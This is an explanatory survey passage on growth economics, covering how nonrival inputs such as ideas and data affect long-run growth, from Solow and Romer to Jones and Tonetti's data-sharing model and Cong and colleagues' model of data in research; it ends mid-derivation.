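# Data as a nonrival input to economic growth

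## Rival and nonrival inputs in growth theory before data (1956–1995)

Data are the records that people, machines and firms leave behind: driving logs, medical histories, labelled photographs, lists of purchases. Economists count them as an input to production, alongside labour and machines. Unlike labour and machines, data are nonrival, meaning that many users can work with the same data at the same time without leaving less for anyone else. Since 2018 economists have built nonrival data into models of economic growth, the mathematical accounts of why output per person rises over decades and centuries. The main question is whether nonrival data make an economy grow faster permanently, or only make it richer by some fixed proportion, after which growth returns to its old rate. The tools for answering it come from work on capital, labour and ideas between 1956 and 1995.

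### Why more capital is not enough

A production function is a rule that gives the output an economy can make from any set of inputs. In 1956 Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, worked with two inputs, capital K (machines, buildings) and labour L:

Y = F(K, L)

He assumed constant returns to scale, so doubling both capital and labor doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises output by less, because a second computer helps a clerk less than the first one did. In the standard Cobb-Douglas form, Y = K^a · L^(1−a) with a between 0 and 1, if a is one third, an economy needs eight times as much capital per worker to double output per worker.

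Solow then let people save a fraction s of output, which becomes new capital, while the labour force grows at a rate n. With k for capital per worker,

dk/dt = s · F(k, 1) − n · k

The first term is the new capital that saving provides for each worker. The second is the capital needed to equip new workers as well as existing ones. As k rises, the first term grows more and more slowly because of diminishing returns, while the second rises linearly. When the two are equal, k stops changing. From then on, output grows as fast as the labour force, so output per head stays constant.

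In the Cobb-Douglas case, output per head settles at (s/n)^(a/(1−a)). If a is one third, a country that doubles its saving rate ends up about 41 percent richer per head and then stops getting richer. Economists call this one-off rise in the path of output a level effect, and a lasting rise in the growth rate a growth effect.

Solow recognized that the result depends on the shape of the curve. He drew one case in which an economy is so productive and saves so much that capital and income per head rise without limit, which can happen if the return to capital never falls too low. The AK models of the 1980s explored this kind of case, but the evidence has not supported them well. In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, the economist Charles Jones (1995) estimated that a permanent rise in investment affects growth for only eight to ten years. Outside that special case, lasting growth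 per head has to come from better technology, and Solow's model does not explain where technology comes from.

### Ideas, and the replication argument

In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), Paul Romer distinguished rivalry from excludability, two properties of goods that are easily confused. Rivalry depends only on technology. A good is rival if one person's use of it precludes another's, as with an hour of an engineer's time, and nonrival if any number of people can use it without getting in each other's way, as with the engineer's design. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, which depends on the law as well as on technology. Computer code is nonrival, but copyright and encryption make it excludable. A parking space at a shopping centre is rival but in practice not excludable, because guarding it costs more than it is worth. Basic science is nonrival and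 nonexcludable, which makes it a public good. Romer was interested in goods that are nonrival and at least partly excludable, because private firms have a reason to produce them.

Romer begins his argument about how nonrival inputs affect production with the example of a factory. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering on the design of a 20-megabyte disk drive. With a $10 million plant and 100 workers, it then makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer's text has "trillion" megabytes, evidently a slip for trillion bytes.) To double output, the firm needs a second plant and another 100 workers, but both plants can use the same design. If the firm had instead spent 20,000 hours on the design and come up with a 30-megabyte drive that the same plant could make, two plants and 200 workers would produce 6 million megabytes. Doubling every input, including design hours,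 would therefore triple output.

In symbols, let X stand for all the rival inputs and N for the stock of knowledge. Copying the rival inputs λ times over gives

F(N, λX) = λ · F(N, X)

and so, as long as knowledge is useful at all, multiplying both by λ gives more than λ times the output:

F(λN, λX) > λ · F(N, X)

This is increasing returns to scale. The argument holds even if no one could copy a whole factory exactly, because a full list of what one would have to copy does not include the design.

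Increasing returns conflict with the usual account of competitive markets, in which each input is paid its marginal product, the extra output that one more unit of it brings. In the simplest case, Y = N · L, one more worker adds N units of output, so paying all L workers a wage of N takes N · L, which is all of output. One more design adds L units, so paying for all N designs at that rate takes another N · L. Together, these payments are twice the output. More generally, Euler's theorem implies that when there are constant returns to the rival inputs, paying them their marginal products uses up output exactly, leaving nothing to pay for knowledge. If disk drives sold for what the last one cost to make, the firm could cover its wages and the interest on its plant, but not the engineers' 10,000 hours.

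Some input therefore has to receive less than its marginal product. In Solow's model, that input is technology, which everyone can use for free. In Romer's model, each design has an owner who holds a patent, sells the product above its production cost and uses the difference to recover the cost of research. The patent stops other firms from making the widget, but another inventor can still read the patent application and learn something useful for designing a "wodget". The same design is used in both manufacturing and research, but its owner can charge only the manufacturers.

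Nonrivalry also changes what it takes to raise output per head. In Solow's economy, output per head depends on capital per head, so each additional worker needs another machine. With ideas, output per head depends on the total stock. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of Romer's work, explains that one more computer makes one worker more productive, while the code for the first spreadsheet made any number of workers more productive. For output per head to keep growing, the total stock of knowledge has to keep growing, even if the amount per person does not.

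### How fast knowledge grows

Whether the stock does keep growing depends on how researchers add to it. Let N again be the stock of knowledge, which Romer measured by the number of designs and so of distinct products ("varieties" in this literature). L_R is the number of researchers and ε their efficiency. Then

dN/dt = ε · L_R · N^φ

The exponent φ measures how much existing knowledge helps researchers produce more. If φ is zero, a researcher produces the same number of designs a year regardless of how many already exist. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive. If φ is negative, each new discovery takes more work because the easy ones have already been made.

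Romer set φ at 1. Dividing both sides by N then gives a growth rate of ε · L_R, so a research workforce of constant size keeps knowledge growing at a constant rate forever, and doubling the workforce doubles the rate. Any policy that moves people into research has a growth effect. Models in which growth continues with a constant population and responds to policy in this way are called fully endogenous. Romer acknowledged how much depends on the exponent, writing that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He defended the assumption by saying that recent history gave no sign of research opportunities running out.

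The assumption implies that if the research workforce grows with the population, the growth rate should rise too. Romer himself held population fixed and argued that growth depends on the stock of human capital (education and training), so a large population alone is not enough. But human capital and research staff have also grown a great deal, and growth rates have not risen with them. Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of US output per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5 percent too high. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year up to 1929 and 1.75 percent afterwards, while the number of scientists and engineers in research rose exponentially.

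The statistics behind this are less precise than the forecast suggests. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in average growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. Even a rise of 1.88 points would only about double growth. If φ were 1, tripling research effort should triple the growth rate, so the test is still evidence against Romer's exponent.

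In a second paper of the same year, Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified Romer's model to fit this record. The change is to let φ be less than 1, and the shortest derivation of what follows is in a later survey, Jones (1998), in *Growth*. Dividing the knowledge equation by N now gives

growth rate of N = ε · L_R / N^(1−φ)

As knowledge accumulates, the denominator rises and drags the growth rate down. The rate can stay constant only if the number of researchers rises just fast enough to offset this. In the long run researchers cannot multiply faster than the population, which grows at rate n, so

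long-run growth rate = n / (1 − φ)

With population growth of 1 percent and φ at one half, knowledge grows at 2 percent a year, and so does output per person if it is proportional to knowledge. The formula includes neither the share of people in research nor ε. If the population stops growing, the growth rate gradually falls towards zero. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because people make the discoveries on purpose, but ordinary policy can't change the long-run rate.

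Policy can still have very large level effects. Suppose that, in the example just given, the share of people in research doubles from 1 to 2 percent. Growth of knowledge immediately jumps from 2 to 4 percent, then slowly falls back. By the equation, it is still about 3 percent after forty years. When it has returned to 2 percent, the stock of knowledge is four times what it would otherwise have been. A level effect can therefore look like a lasting rise in growth for a working lifetime, and a few decades of good figures are not enough to tell the two apart. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, argues that level effects of this kind have kept US growth well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years. He attributes them to rising education, rising research intensity and a better allocation of resources, none of which can continue forever.

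Direct estimates of φ also come out below 1, the value in Romer's model. In his review of Romer, Jones reports that Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb measured how much growth a given amount of research effort produces and found that it falls by about 5 percent a year in a typical case. Their figures imply a φ of roughly 0.75 for semiconductors, 0 for firm-level data and −2 for the economy as a whole.

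Several economists have tried to keep Romer's growth effects without the dependence on size. In their models, the number of product lines rises with the population, so each line has the same number of researchers as before and a larger country does not grow faster. Jones showed that this result requires product lines to grow at exactly the same rate as the population. If they grow more slowly, the dependence on size returns, and if they grow faster, long-run growth again follows population growth. He also notes in the 2019 review that the link between population and growth remains in dispute.

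In a thought experiment in that review, Jones supposes that knowledge is rival and has to be shared out like machinery, but keeps φ at 1. Output per head still grows forever, because the knowledge equation alone is enough to drive it. With φ below 1, growth in output per head depends on nonrivalry, since only a nonrival stock can grow in step with population and still leave each person with more to work with. Jones adds that nonrivalry may be the reason φ could be as high as 1 in the first place. Whether more of an input raises growth or only the level of output therefore depends on φ and on how the input enters the knowledge equation, not on nonrivalry alone.

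### How data differ from ideas

Designs and data are both nonrival, but Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, distinguish between them. They define "information" as everything that can be written out in full as a string of ones and zeros. An idea is information that contains instructions for making a product, and data are all other information. In terms of production functions, an idea is the function F itself, while data are one of its inputs.

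Jones and Tonetti's main example is the self-driving car. The data are readings from cameras and other sensors, together with what expert drivers did at those moments. Engineers use the data to estimate the parameters of a very large statistical model that predicts what an expert would do next. The resulting program is an idea, a set of instructions that can run in one car or a million, and the data were an input to making it. The distinction between data and ideas is less clear in other cases. Jones and Tonetti list the human genome as an example of data. Although the genome is a set of instructions, it counts as data because it does not tell a firm how to make a product. The distinction is still useful in growth models because a firm can collect twice as much data and go on using the same idea.

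The replication argument also applies to data. Two plants can use the same set of logs, just as they can use the same design, so production has constant returns to labour and increasing returns to labour and data together. Jones and Tonetti model a firm's output as its labour multiplied by D^η, where D is the quantity of data and η measures how strongly output responds to data. With η below 1, each further batch of data adds less output than the one before, but output can still grow without limit as data accumulate. Data used only to improve forecasts can raise output only up to a limit.

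Data also come into being in a way that neither labour nor capital does. Nobody has to give up consumption to make them, as Solow's savers must to build a machine. They are a by-product of consumption: each mile that someone drives adds a mile to the log. Supplying them has a cost of another kind, which is the loss of privacy. Cong, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Endogenous Growth Under Multiple Uses of Data*, put both features into the description of the consumer. A person who consumes c and supplies an amount of data d has, at each moment, a well-being of

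ln c − κ · d² / 2

where κ is the weight on privacy. Because d is squared, handing over twice as much data does four times the harm. Nor can anyone supply more data than their consumption has generated.

A worker's skills stay with the worker, but the record of a driver's trips may belong to the driver or to the carmaker, depending on the law. Whoever holds the data can usually keep others from using it. Ideas are harder to contain because engineers take what they know with them when they change jobs. A large data set is easier to monitor and encrypt, and Jones and Tonetti observe that machine learning methods are public while each firm keeps its driving data to itself. Data can therefore be more excludable than ideas even though they are just as nonrival, and a firm may withhold a data set that others could use without depleting it.

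### Three kinds of nonrivalry

"Nonrival" covers several ways to use the same data, and they enter a growth model in different places. Cong and colleagues distinguish three, and the driving logs of a fleet of cars can illustrate all of them.

An input is horizontally nonrival if many firms can use it at the same time. For example, several carmakers can train their braking software on the same full set of driving logs at once. A test driver's time is rival, because a driver working for one carmaker can't work for another during the same hour.

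Temporal nonrivalry (the papers often call it "dynamic") means that an input used in one period can be used again in later ones. Engineers can return to this year's logs next year. Even if they never do, they still have the software they built with the logs and what they learned in building it. The logs may lose value as roads and cars change, but that would happen whether or not anyone had used them, so it is compatible with nonrivalry.

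Vertical nonrivalry means that an input can be used in production and research at the same time. The logs that improve the cars now on sale can also be used in research on the next driving system, whereas an engineer has to choose between the two jobs. The same contrast holds for knowledge in general. In the growth model in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026), the whole stock of knowledge appears in both the equation for output and the equation for new knowledge, while labour and savings have to be split between them.

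The designs in Romer's model already share many of data's properties. Unlike skills, they outlast the people who made them, and they can be used in manufacturing and research at the same time. But each design goes to a single patent-holder, so the model does not include many firms producing with the same design. Shared use by competing producers is the obvious possibility for data, and economists modelled it first.

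## The same data used by many firms at once (2018–2020)

Jones and Tonetti circulated a first draft of their model of nonrival data in October 2018, then a working paper in 2019 and a final version in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They mainly asked whether people are better off when firms or customers own customer data. In the abstract of a 2018 conference version, they also reported that sharing data can make an economy grow faster even in a semi-endogenous model, where ordinary policies leave the long-run growth rate unchanged.

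### How output and data feed each other

The model economy has N firms. Each makes its own variety of a product, such as one make of self-driving car. Firm i's output depends on its workers L_i and its data D_i as before:

Y_i = D_i^η · L_i

Output here includes quality. For example, a car with a little data can brake in an emergency, and with more it can drive on a motorway or through heavy traffic. Jones and Tonetti set η at 0.06, based on a rough guess that data account for about 5 percent of GDP. At that value, doubling a firm's data raises its output by only about 4 percent.

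Each unit that people consume generates one unit of data, so firm i's customers generate Y_i units. The firm may also learn from other firms' customers:

D_i = [αx + (1−α)x̃N] · Y_i

Here x is the fraction of its own customers' data that the firm uses, and x̃ is the fraction of other firms' data that it can use. The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how useful the firm's own data are relative to other firms' data. All firms are the same size, so the customers of N firms together generate N · Y_i units of data.

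The N in this equation comes from horizontal nonrivalry, which lets every firm use all N · Y_i units of data at once. If data were rival, the firms would have to divide those units among themselves, so each would get Y_i and N would drop out.

Let A stand for the expression in square brackets. Output depends on data and data depend on output, so putting the second equation into the first gives

Y_i = (A · Y_i)^η · L_i

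and solving for Y_i gives

Y_i = (A^η · L_i)^(1/(1−η))

The exponent 1/(1−η) comes from a feedback loop between output and data. If a firm hires 1 percent more workers, they produce 1 percent more output, which brings in 1 percent more data. The extra data raise output by another η percent, which brings in more data, and so on. In total, output rises by 1 + η + η² + … = 1/(1−η) percent, or about 1.06 percent when η is 0.06.

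If η were 1 or more, this sum would be infinite. In a market economy, η also has to be below 1/σ, where σ measures how easily buyers substitute one variety for another. A growing firm has to cut its price to find more buyers, and if its gains from data outweighed those price cuts, it would grow without limit.

Sharing data raises A. Suppose there are 100 carmakers, α is one half, and each firm uses all the data it is allowed to. A is 0.5 if they share nothing and 50.5 if they all pool their logs. Pooling gives each carmaker about a hundred times as much data per car sold, which by the last equation raises its output by about 34 percent with the same staff.

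### From one firm to the growth rate

Jones and Tonetti combine the varieties with a standard formula in which people like variety. With N firms of equal size, total output is

Y = N^(σ/(σ−1)) · Y_i

If σ is 4, spreading the same workforce over twice as many varieties raises total output by about 26 percent, even before data come into it. Each firm has L_i = L/N workers, where L is the population, so output per person is

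Y/L = N^(1/(σ−1)) · (A · L_i)^(η/(1−η))

The first factor is the gain from variety, which Romer's designs also bring. The second is the gain from data.

The growth rate then depends on how fast N rises. Designing a new variety takes a fixed amount of labour, however many varieties already exist, so φ is 0 in the knowledge equation. In the long run the number of firms grows at the same rate as the population, n, and the number of workers per firm stays constant. A larger economy has more firms, but they are no bigger. (In the full model some people design varieties instead of producing them. Their share of the workforce is constant in the long run, so it affects the level of output and not its growth rate.)

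If firms share data, A rises with N. Once there are many firms, each firm's own data make up a negligible part of what it uses, and A grows at rate n as well. Both factors in the output equation therefore grow:

long-run growth per person with broad sharing = [1/(σ−1) + η/(1−η)] · n

If a law bans data sales, x̃ is 0 and A is αx, which does not change. Only the gain from variety remains:

long-run growth per person with a ban = n/(σ−1)

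In the working paper's example, σ is 4, η is 0.06 and n is 2 percent. The two terms in the first formula are then 0.333 and 0.064. Output per person grows by 0.79 percent a year with sharing and by 0.67 percent with a ban, so it doubles in about 87 years instead of 104. Jones and Tonetti chose 2 percent for n as a compromise between population growth in rich countries (about 1 percent) and growth in the research workforce (about 4 percent). Both rates of output growth are below those of actual rich economies, because the model leaves out other improvements to existing products.

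Data sharing between firms therefore affects long-run growth in this model, but only by raising the number that multiplies the population growth rate, n. If the population stops growing, long-run growth per person is zero with or without a ban on sharing. Jones and Tonetti describe their results as almost entirely level effects, which would also appear in an economy that did not grow.

The additional growth comes from the nonrivalry of data and does not depend on increasing returns inside each firm. In an appendix to the published article, Jones and Tonetti replace the production function with Y_i = D_i^η · L_i^(1−η), so that a firm with twice the workers and twice the data produces only twice as much. The growth formula stays the same because each firm still uses data from a growing number of other firms.

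### Ten firms or a quarter of all firms

Some kinds of data sharing do not raise growth. Suppose each firm sells its data to ten others. Each firm then uses data from ten other firms as well as its own, however many firms the economy has, so the number of firms, N, drops out of the data equation. Output is a fixed proportion higher than under a ban on sharing, but it grows at the same rate.

If each firm sells to a quarter of all the others, doubling the number of firms also doubles the number that each firm learns from. A is again proportional to N, and growth is 0.79 percent. Compared with selling to everyone, selling to a quarter cuts A to a quarter of its value, which permanently lowers the level of output per person by about 8 percent. The growth effect depends on whether the number of firms that can use a data set grows as fast as the economy.

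It also depends on the assumption that firms do not get bigger. In a note, Jones and Tonetti let the number of firms grow in proportion to L^β instead of L, so the average firm has L^(1−β) workers. If β is below 1, firms grow with the population, and each collects more data from its own customers even if sharing is banned. With sharing, the data available to each firm grow with the whole population whatever β is.

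The difference in growth between sharing and a ban is then β · η/(1−η) · n, by the output equation. If β is 1, this is the 0.13 percentage points of the example. If β is 0, so that a fixed number of firms get larger, the difference disappears and sharing has only a level effect. Jones and Tonetti defend setting β at 1 by pointing out that the distribution of firm sizes in the United States seems to have been stable.

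Borders matter for the same reason. Growth economists do not expect Luxembourg's small size to make it much poorer than Germany, because ideas from everywhere eventually reach both countries. Data are easier to contain than ideas, and if data stayed within each country, a country with ten times the population would in this model have about 16 percent higher output per person from data alone. Jones and Tonetti raise this as a possible advantage for China but leave open whether it exists.

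### Why data cannot have a competitive price

Jones and Tonetti originally hoped to model the trade in data as perfectly competitive, meaning that anyone can buy or sell any amount at the going price. Nonrivalry makes this impossible, because a trader could buy one copy of a set of driving logs and sell it at the same price to every carmaker. The first sale would cover the cost, and every later one would be pure profit. At any positive price, traders would want to sell without limit, so no competitive equilibrium exists in which a positive and finite amount of data changes hands, as Jones and Tonetti explain in a 2020 column.

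They therefore put a data intermediary between buyers and sellers. It buys data from each source once, combines them into a bundle and sells the same bundle to every firm. There is only one intermediary, but others could enter at almost no cost, so it can charge only enough to break even. If it pays p for a unit of data and sells that unit to N firms, it breaks even by charging each firm p/N. In a competitive market, the buying and selling prices would have to be equal.

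When firms own the data and are all identical, each firm pays the intermediary exactly as much as it receives from it. In effect, each firm shares a fraction of its own data and gets the same fraction of every other firm's data in return.

### Who decides how much to share

Firms that own data sell little of it, even on terms that look attractive, because they fear being displaced. Jones and Tonetti assume that the more competitors know about a product, the more likely a newcomer is to take it over. In their example, a firm that sold all its data would face a 20 percent chance of displacement each year and could expect to last five years. The firm sells data until the revenue from selling a little more equals the added expected loss from displacement. In the example, it sells 13 percent of its data, which puts the risk at about 0.3 percent a year.

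In this model, displacement hurts the firm that loses its product but not society, because the product stays on the market under a new owner. Firms withhold data to avoid this private loss. They could also avoid it by merging, because the departments of one company can share data without helping a competitor. Jones and Tonetti note that the firms in their model would like to merge into a single firm covering the whole economy, which would create an antitrust problem.

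Firms also overuse the data they keep. They already own it and give no weight to their customers' privacy, so they use all of it.

To judge how far this is from the best outcome, Jones and Tonetti calculate what a social planner would do. In a large economy, a person's well-being at any moment comes to ln c − κx̃²/2, with consumption c and privacy weight κ as before. (The privacy cost of x, the data used by the firm a person bought from, becomes negligible as the number of firms grows.) The planner goes on sharing until the gain in consumption from a little more sharing equals the loss of privacy:

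η / ((1−η) · x̃) = κ · x̃

so that x̃ = √(η / ((1−η) · κ)). With κ at 0.2, sharing all data would hurt people as much as losing 10 percent of their consumption. Jones and Tonetti intend this to be a large cost. They cite a survey by Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) in which most of the MIT students asked were willing to give away the email addresses of three close friends for a free pizza. Even so, the planner shares 56 percent of all data.

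If consumers own the data, they can sell the same record twice. One licence lets the company that made the product use the record, and another lets the intermediary bundle it for everybody else. Firms charge about 5 percent more for their products because they know buyers will earn money from their data, and consumers recover the difference when they sell the data. Consumers consider their own privacy but don't worry about which firms survive. In slides for a 2019 talk, Tonetti gave the example of a car buyer, who cares about the car's price and quality but not the company's name, while the company's owners do care whether it goes out of business.

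Consumers sell 49 percent of their data, slightly less than the planner would like. Firms with market power charge more than cost but do not capture the full social value of their products, so they value data less than society does and pay too little for data. The formula for x̃ therefore multiplies the planner's figure by √((σ−1)/σ), which is about 0.87 when σ is 4.

Finally, a government might ban data sales to protect privacy. Firms could then use their own data but not each other's. Jones and Tonetti note that a right to opt out of data sales could have much the same effect. A consumer who is not paid for data has only the loss of privacy to consider, and so has good reason to opt out.

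The table gives the results from the 2019 working paper. Welfare is the fraction of the planner's consumption that would leave people as well off as they are under each rule.

| Who decides | Firm's use of its own data | Data shared with other firms | Consumption (planner = 100) | Growth per year | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 56% | 56% | 100 | 0.79% | 1 |
| Consumers own data | 49% | 49% | 99 | 0.79% | 0.995 |
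| Firms own data | 100% | 13% | 90 | 0.79% | 0.925 |
| Data sales banned | 100% | 0% | 49 | 0.67% | 0.396 |

In slides presented in March 2020, Jones and Tonetti report lower welfare for the last three rules (0.989, 0.892 and 0.343), and growth of 0.67 percent with sharing and 0.50 percent without. The slides list the same parameters as the working paper, but those growth rates would require a σ of 5 and an η of about 0.08, so the two sets of results evidently describe different economies. The rules rank in the same order in both. The American Economic Association (2020), summarizing the published article, reports that firms sell their competitors 25 percent of the data that consumers would sell, which is close to the working paper's ratio of 13 to 49.

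The growth rate is the same whether firms or consumers own the data, even though firms share only about a quarter as much of it (13 percent, compared with 49 percent under consumer ownership). The data that firms sell goes to all other firms, and a constant share of a growing total grows as fast as the total, however small the share. Ownership therefore affects the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Of the rules in the table, only the ban lowers long-run growth.

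Most of the loss from a ban is also a level effect, because consumption falls by half at once. Slower growth accounts for a little over a quarter of the welfare loss (measured in logarithms), and this share would be smaller if people were less patient. In the example, they discount the future by only 0.5 percent a year after allowing for population growth, so a gap of 0.13 percentage points in growth adds up to a large loss over time.

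Banning the sale of data could halve consumption, even though data is worth only 5 percent of GDP, because so many firms can use the same data. The example has a workforce of 100 million and about 100,000 firms, all of which can learn equally well from each other. Sharing gives each firm more than 50,000 times as much data per unit of output as it would have alone, and 50,000 raised to the power 0.064 is about 2.

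Jones and Tonetti warn that the example is an illustration and that the model might better describe a single industry, such as radiology or self-driving cars. If only ten firms shared data at the planner's level, the same equation would put the gain from sharing at about 12 percent. The figure of 0.396 is therefore not a forecast of the loss a privacy law would cause.

The comparison between consumer and firm ownership holds up better when the parameters change. Jones and Tonetti varied the weight on privacy and the displacement risk over wide ranges, with η at 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12. Welfare under consumer ownership was on average 3 to 8 percent higher than under firm ownership, and at worst 0.7 percent lower. Firm ownership gives slightly higher welfare when the risk of displacement is low and people care a great deal about privacy. When the risk is low enough, firms happen to sell about as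 much data as the planner would, and if it falls further, they sell too much.

### Exclusive deals

The case for consumer ownership depends on a restriction on contracts. According to the Coase theorem, it does not matter who owns something at first if people can bargain freely, because it will end up wherever it is worth most to those who bargain. Suppose consumers own their driving data and a carmaker fears being displaced. The carmaker could offer each buyer a discount for promising not to sell the data to anyone else. Each buyer would accept if the discount was large enough, since one person's records make almost no difference to the quality of other companies' cars. If all buyers accepted, the result would be the same as if the carmaker had owned the data from the start.

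Jones and Tonetti rule this out by assuming that consumers cannot commit to selling to only one firm, either because the law forbids exclusive contracts or because nobody can enforce them. The problem exists only for nonrival goods, since someone who sells an apple cannot sell it again. They likewise assume that a firm cannot commit to refrain from using or selling the data it owns, citing many news stories of companies that used or sold data despite their stated policies. The near-optimal result therefore comes from consumer ownership combined with a bar on exclusive deals, and a law that only transferred ownership might change very little. The growth formulas do not depend on this assumption, because they require only that a lasting fraction of the data reaches a growing number of firms, whoever sells it.

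Another limitation is that all consumers in the model are identical. *Privacy for Sale* (Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp, 2026) drops this assumption in a model with one seller, a consumer whose willingness to pay is private information, and a third party, such as an advertiser, that buys the consumer's data. The paper compares unrestricted data sales, a ban on data sales, and a market in which sellers can make binding promises about privacy. In this market, a seller can offer a cheaper version that allows it to sell the consumer's data and a more expensive private version. Without further assumptions, any of the three arrangements can be the best for all consumers.

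The result depends on whether people who value the product more also mind the use of their data more. If they do, the discount that compensates the most hesitant buyer is too small for the keenest buyers. A ban then tends to suit the keenest buyers, while the market can bring in people who would otherwise not buy. If the keenest buyers mind data use less, the discount more than compensates them, and replacing a ban with a market leaves nobody worse off.

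Dworczak and colleagues conclude that a data market is an imperfect but robust compromise. This only partly agrees with Jones and Tonetti, who find consumer control close to optimal for almost any parameters. The two models also include different benefits. In *Privacy for Sale*, a ban can raise the product's price so that fewer people buy it, but data are not an input to production and the model does not include growth. The paper therefore casts doubt on Jones and Tonetti's ranking of ownership rules, but not on their growth result.

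### When other firms' data are useless

Jones and Tonetti also assume that all data are equally useful to all firms. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre at Utah State University, objects that the model "falls apart" without this assumption. Tesla might organise its data so unusually that logs from Uber and Waymo would be useless to it. A term in the model would then become zero, which the Center says would make the whole function undefined.

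The data equation does not support this. If other firms' data are useless, the term (1−α)x̃N is zero, but the term for the firm's own data remains:

D_i = αx · Y_i

Output is then [(αx)^η · L_i]^(1/(1−η)), which is positive. This is also the case of a ban on data sales, for which Jones and Tonetti derive firm size, wages and profits. Output falls to zero only if a firm cannot use its own data either, so they require x to be above zero under a ban.

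The same appendix also includes a version in which a firm's own data and other firms' data are multiplied instead of added. Other firms' data are then indispensable, and a ban on sharing would reduce output to zero. With sharing, the data term in the growth formula becomes (1−α) · η/(1−η), so if α is one half, growth is 0.73 percent instead of 0.79.

The Center argues more convincingly that data are often specific to the company that collected them. It cites interviews by Gabriel Nicholas and Michael Weinberg of New York University's law school, who asked engineers and executives what they could build with data exported from Facebook. Nicholas and Weinberg concluded that rebuilding Facebook from such data would be like rebuilding an office block from its furniture. The Center's other example is the bankruptcy of the casino company Caesars, whose most valuable asset was its customer loyalty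 programme, at nearly $1 billion. According to an official report on the case, the programme was nevertheless likely to be hard to sell, because another company would struggle to fit it into its own. If all data were like this, sharing would add nothing to output or growth, and a ban would protect privacy without reducing either.

Suppose data are only partly specific to each firm, with an α of 0.99, so that a unit of a firm's own data is worth 99 units from elsewhere. With 100,000 firms that share half their data, other firms' data still contribute about 500 times as much as data from a firm's own customers. Output per person is about 22 percent lower than with an α of one half, but long-run growth is still 0.79 percent, as it is for any α below 1 in the additive model.

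The growth effect disappears if data from additional firms become less and less useful as the economy expands. A carmaker may learn a lot from ten close competitors and nothing from the thousands of new firms that make other things. This is the same as selling data to only ten firms, and it leaves only a level effect. Jones and Tonetti cite a study of Amazon that points this way. Bajari and colleagues (2018) found that sales forecasts for a product improved with more weeks of data on that product, but forecasts for a category improved little as the number of products in it grew. The study covers one company and one use of data, but it shows that more sources do not automatically help.

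### Data that vanish after one period

In the model, firms use data in the same period in which consumers generate them, and afterwards the data are worthless. Jones and Tonetti assume this to keep the mathematics manageable, since they then do not have to track a stock of data. The assumption means that the model has no temporal nonrivalry, so many firms can use a year's driving logs at once, but only during that year.

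Dropping the assumption that data vanish after each period would raise output but not long-run growth. Suppose a period is a year and data never lose their value. In the example with sharing, the flow of data to each firm grows by about 2.1 percent a year, so in the long run the firm's stock of data settles at about 47 times the current year's flow. Output per person is then about 28 percent higher than if the data had vanished, but the stock grows at the same rate as the flow, so the growth rate is still 0.79 percent. Lasting data could raise long-run growth only if they did more than accumulate as an input to production, for example by helping people to design new varieties, which in this model takes only labour.

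## Data turned into knowledge that lasts (2019–2021)

*Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy* (Cong, Xie and Zhang, 2021) models an economy in which data help people to invent new products. The three economists completed the first draft in October 2019 and published the final version in *Management Science*. Data lose all their value after one period, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, but what researchers learn from them remains.

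### Data as an input to research

Cong and colleagues start from the knowledge equation of semi-endogenous growth and add data to it:

dN/dt = ε · N^φ · (d · L)^ξ · L_R^(1−ξ)

Each of L people supplies an amount d of data, so the total is d · L. The exponent ξ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of data in research, and 1−ξ is the weight of researchers. When ξ is one half, research firms spend as much on data as on researchers' wages.

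In the model, data have no direct role in production. Workers make final goods using N kinds of intermediate goods, such as sensors or software packages, and each kind began as a research success. As long as the share of people in research stays constant, output per person is proportional to N. Cong and colleagues defend this set-up by pointing out that, although a maker of self-driving cars uses data directly, many other industries buy goods that someone else developed with data.

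### Two ways to outlast the first use

Temporal nonrivalry can mean two things. The first is that raw data, such as driving logs, can be reused by the company that holds them or by a newcomer that buys them. The second is that data can produce lasting knowledge. The data are used once and then disappear, but later inventors build on the product that researchers developed from them. The basic model includes only lasting knowledge, and an extension adds trade in old data.

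Later inventors can learn ideas from existing products for free, but a newcomer who wants old logs has to get them from their holder. Data are also easier to sell than ideas. Veldkamp and Chung (2024), in *Data and the Aggregate Economy*, a review of the field, note that a seller can say exactly how many purchases a data set covers without revealing what the data show. The seller can also split up the data set and offer 1,000 records or 999.

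Data and the knowledge made from it also differ in how they affect privacy. Each reuse of the logs exposes the driver again, but a braking system doesn't reveal where the driver has been. In their follow-up paper on multiple uses of data, Cong and colleagues therefore assume that knowledge made from data causes no further loss of privacy.

Rival inputs can also produce lasting knowledge, however. An engineer's hour is rival, but others can use the resulting design for decades. In the equation above, data and research labour both add to the same stock N. In this model, data differ from research labour mainly in their supply, which depends on how people weigh income against privacy.

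### Why people supply less data as they get richer

A person's well-being at any moment is

(c^(1−θ) − 1)/(1−θ) − d^ω

where c is consumption. The first term is the benefit of consumption, and θ measures how quickly an additional unit loses value as people get richer. The second term is the loss of privacy, and ω, which is above 1, measures how steeply it rises with the amount of data.

People sell data until the income from selling a little more is worth exactly the privacy they lose. If p is the price of data, this means

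ω · d^ω = c^(−θ) · p · d

On a balanced growth path, income from data (p · d) grows as fast as consumption, so the right-hand side is proportional to c^(1−θ). If θ is above 1, as most estimates suggest, it falls as people get richer. Their data earn more money, but money matters less to them, and they give up less privacy for it. With g for the growth rate of output per person,

growth of d = −(θ−1) · g/ω

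The other condition is that knowledge grows at a constant rate, which by the same steps as in Jones's model requires

(1−φ) · g = ξ · (growth of d) + n

Putting the first condition into the second gives the long-run growth rate:

g = ω · n / [(1−φ) · ω + ξ · (θ−1)]

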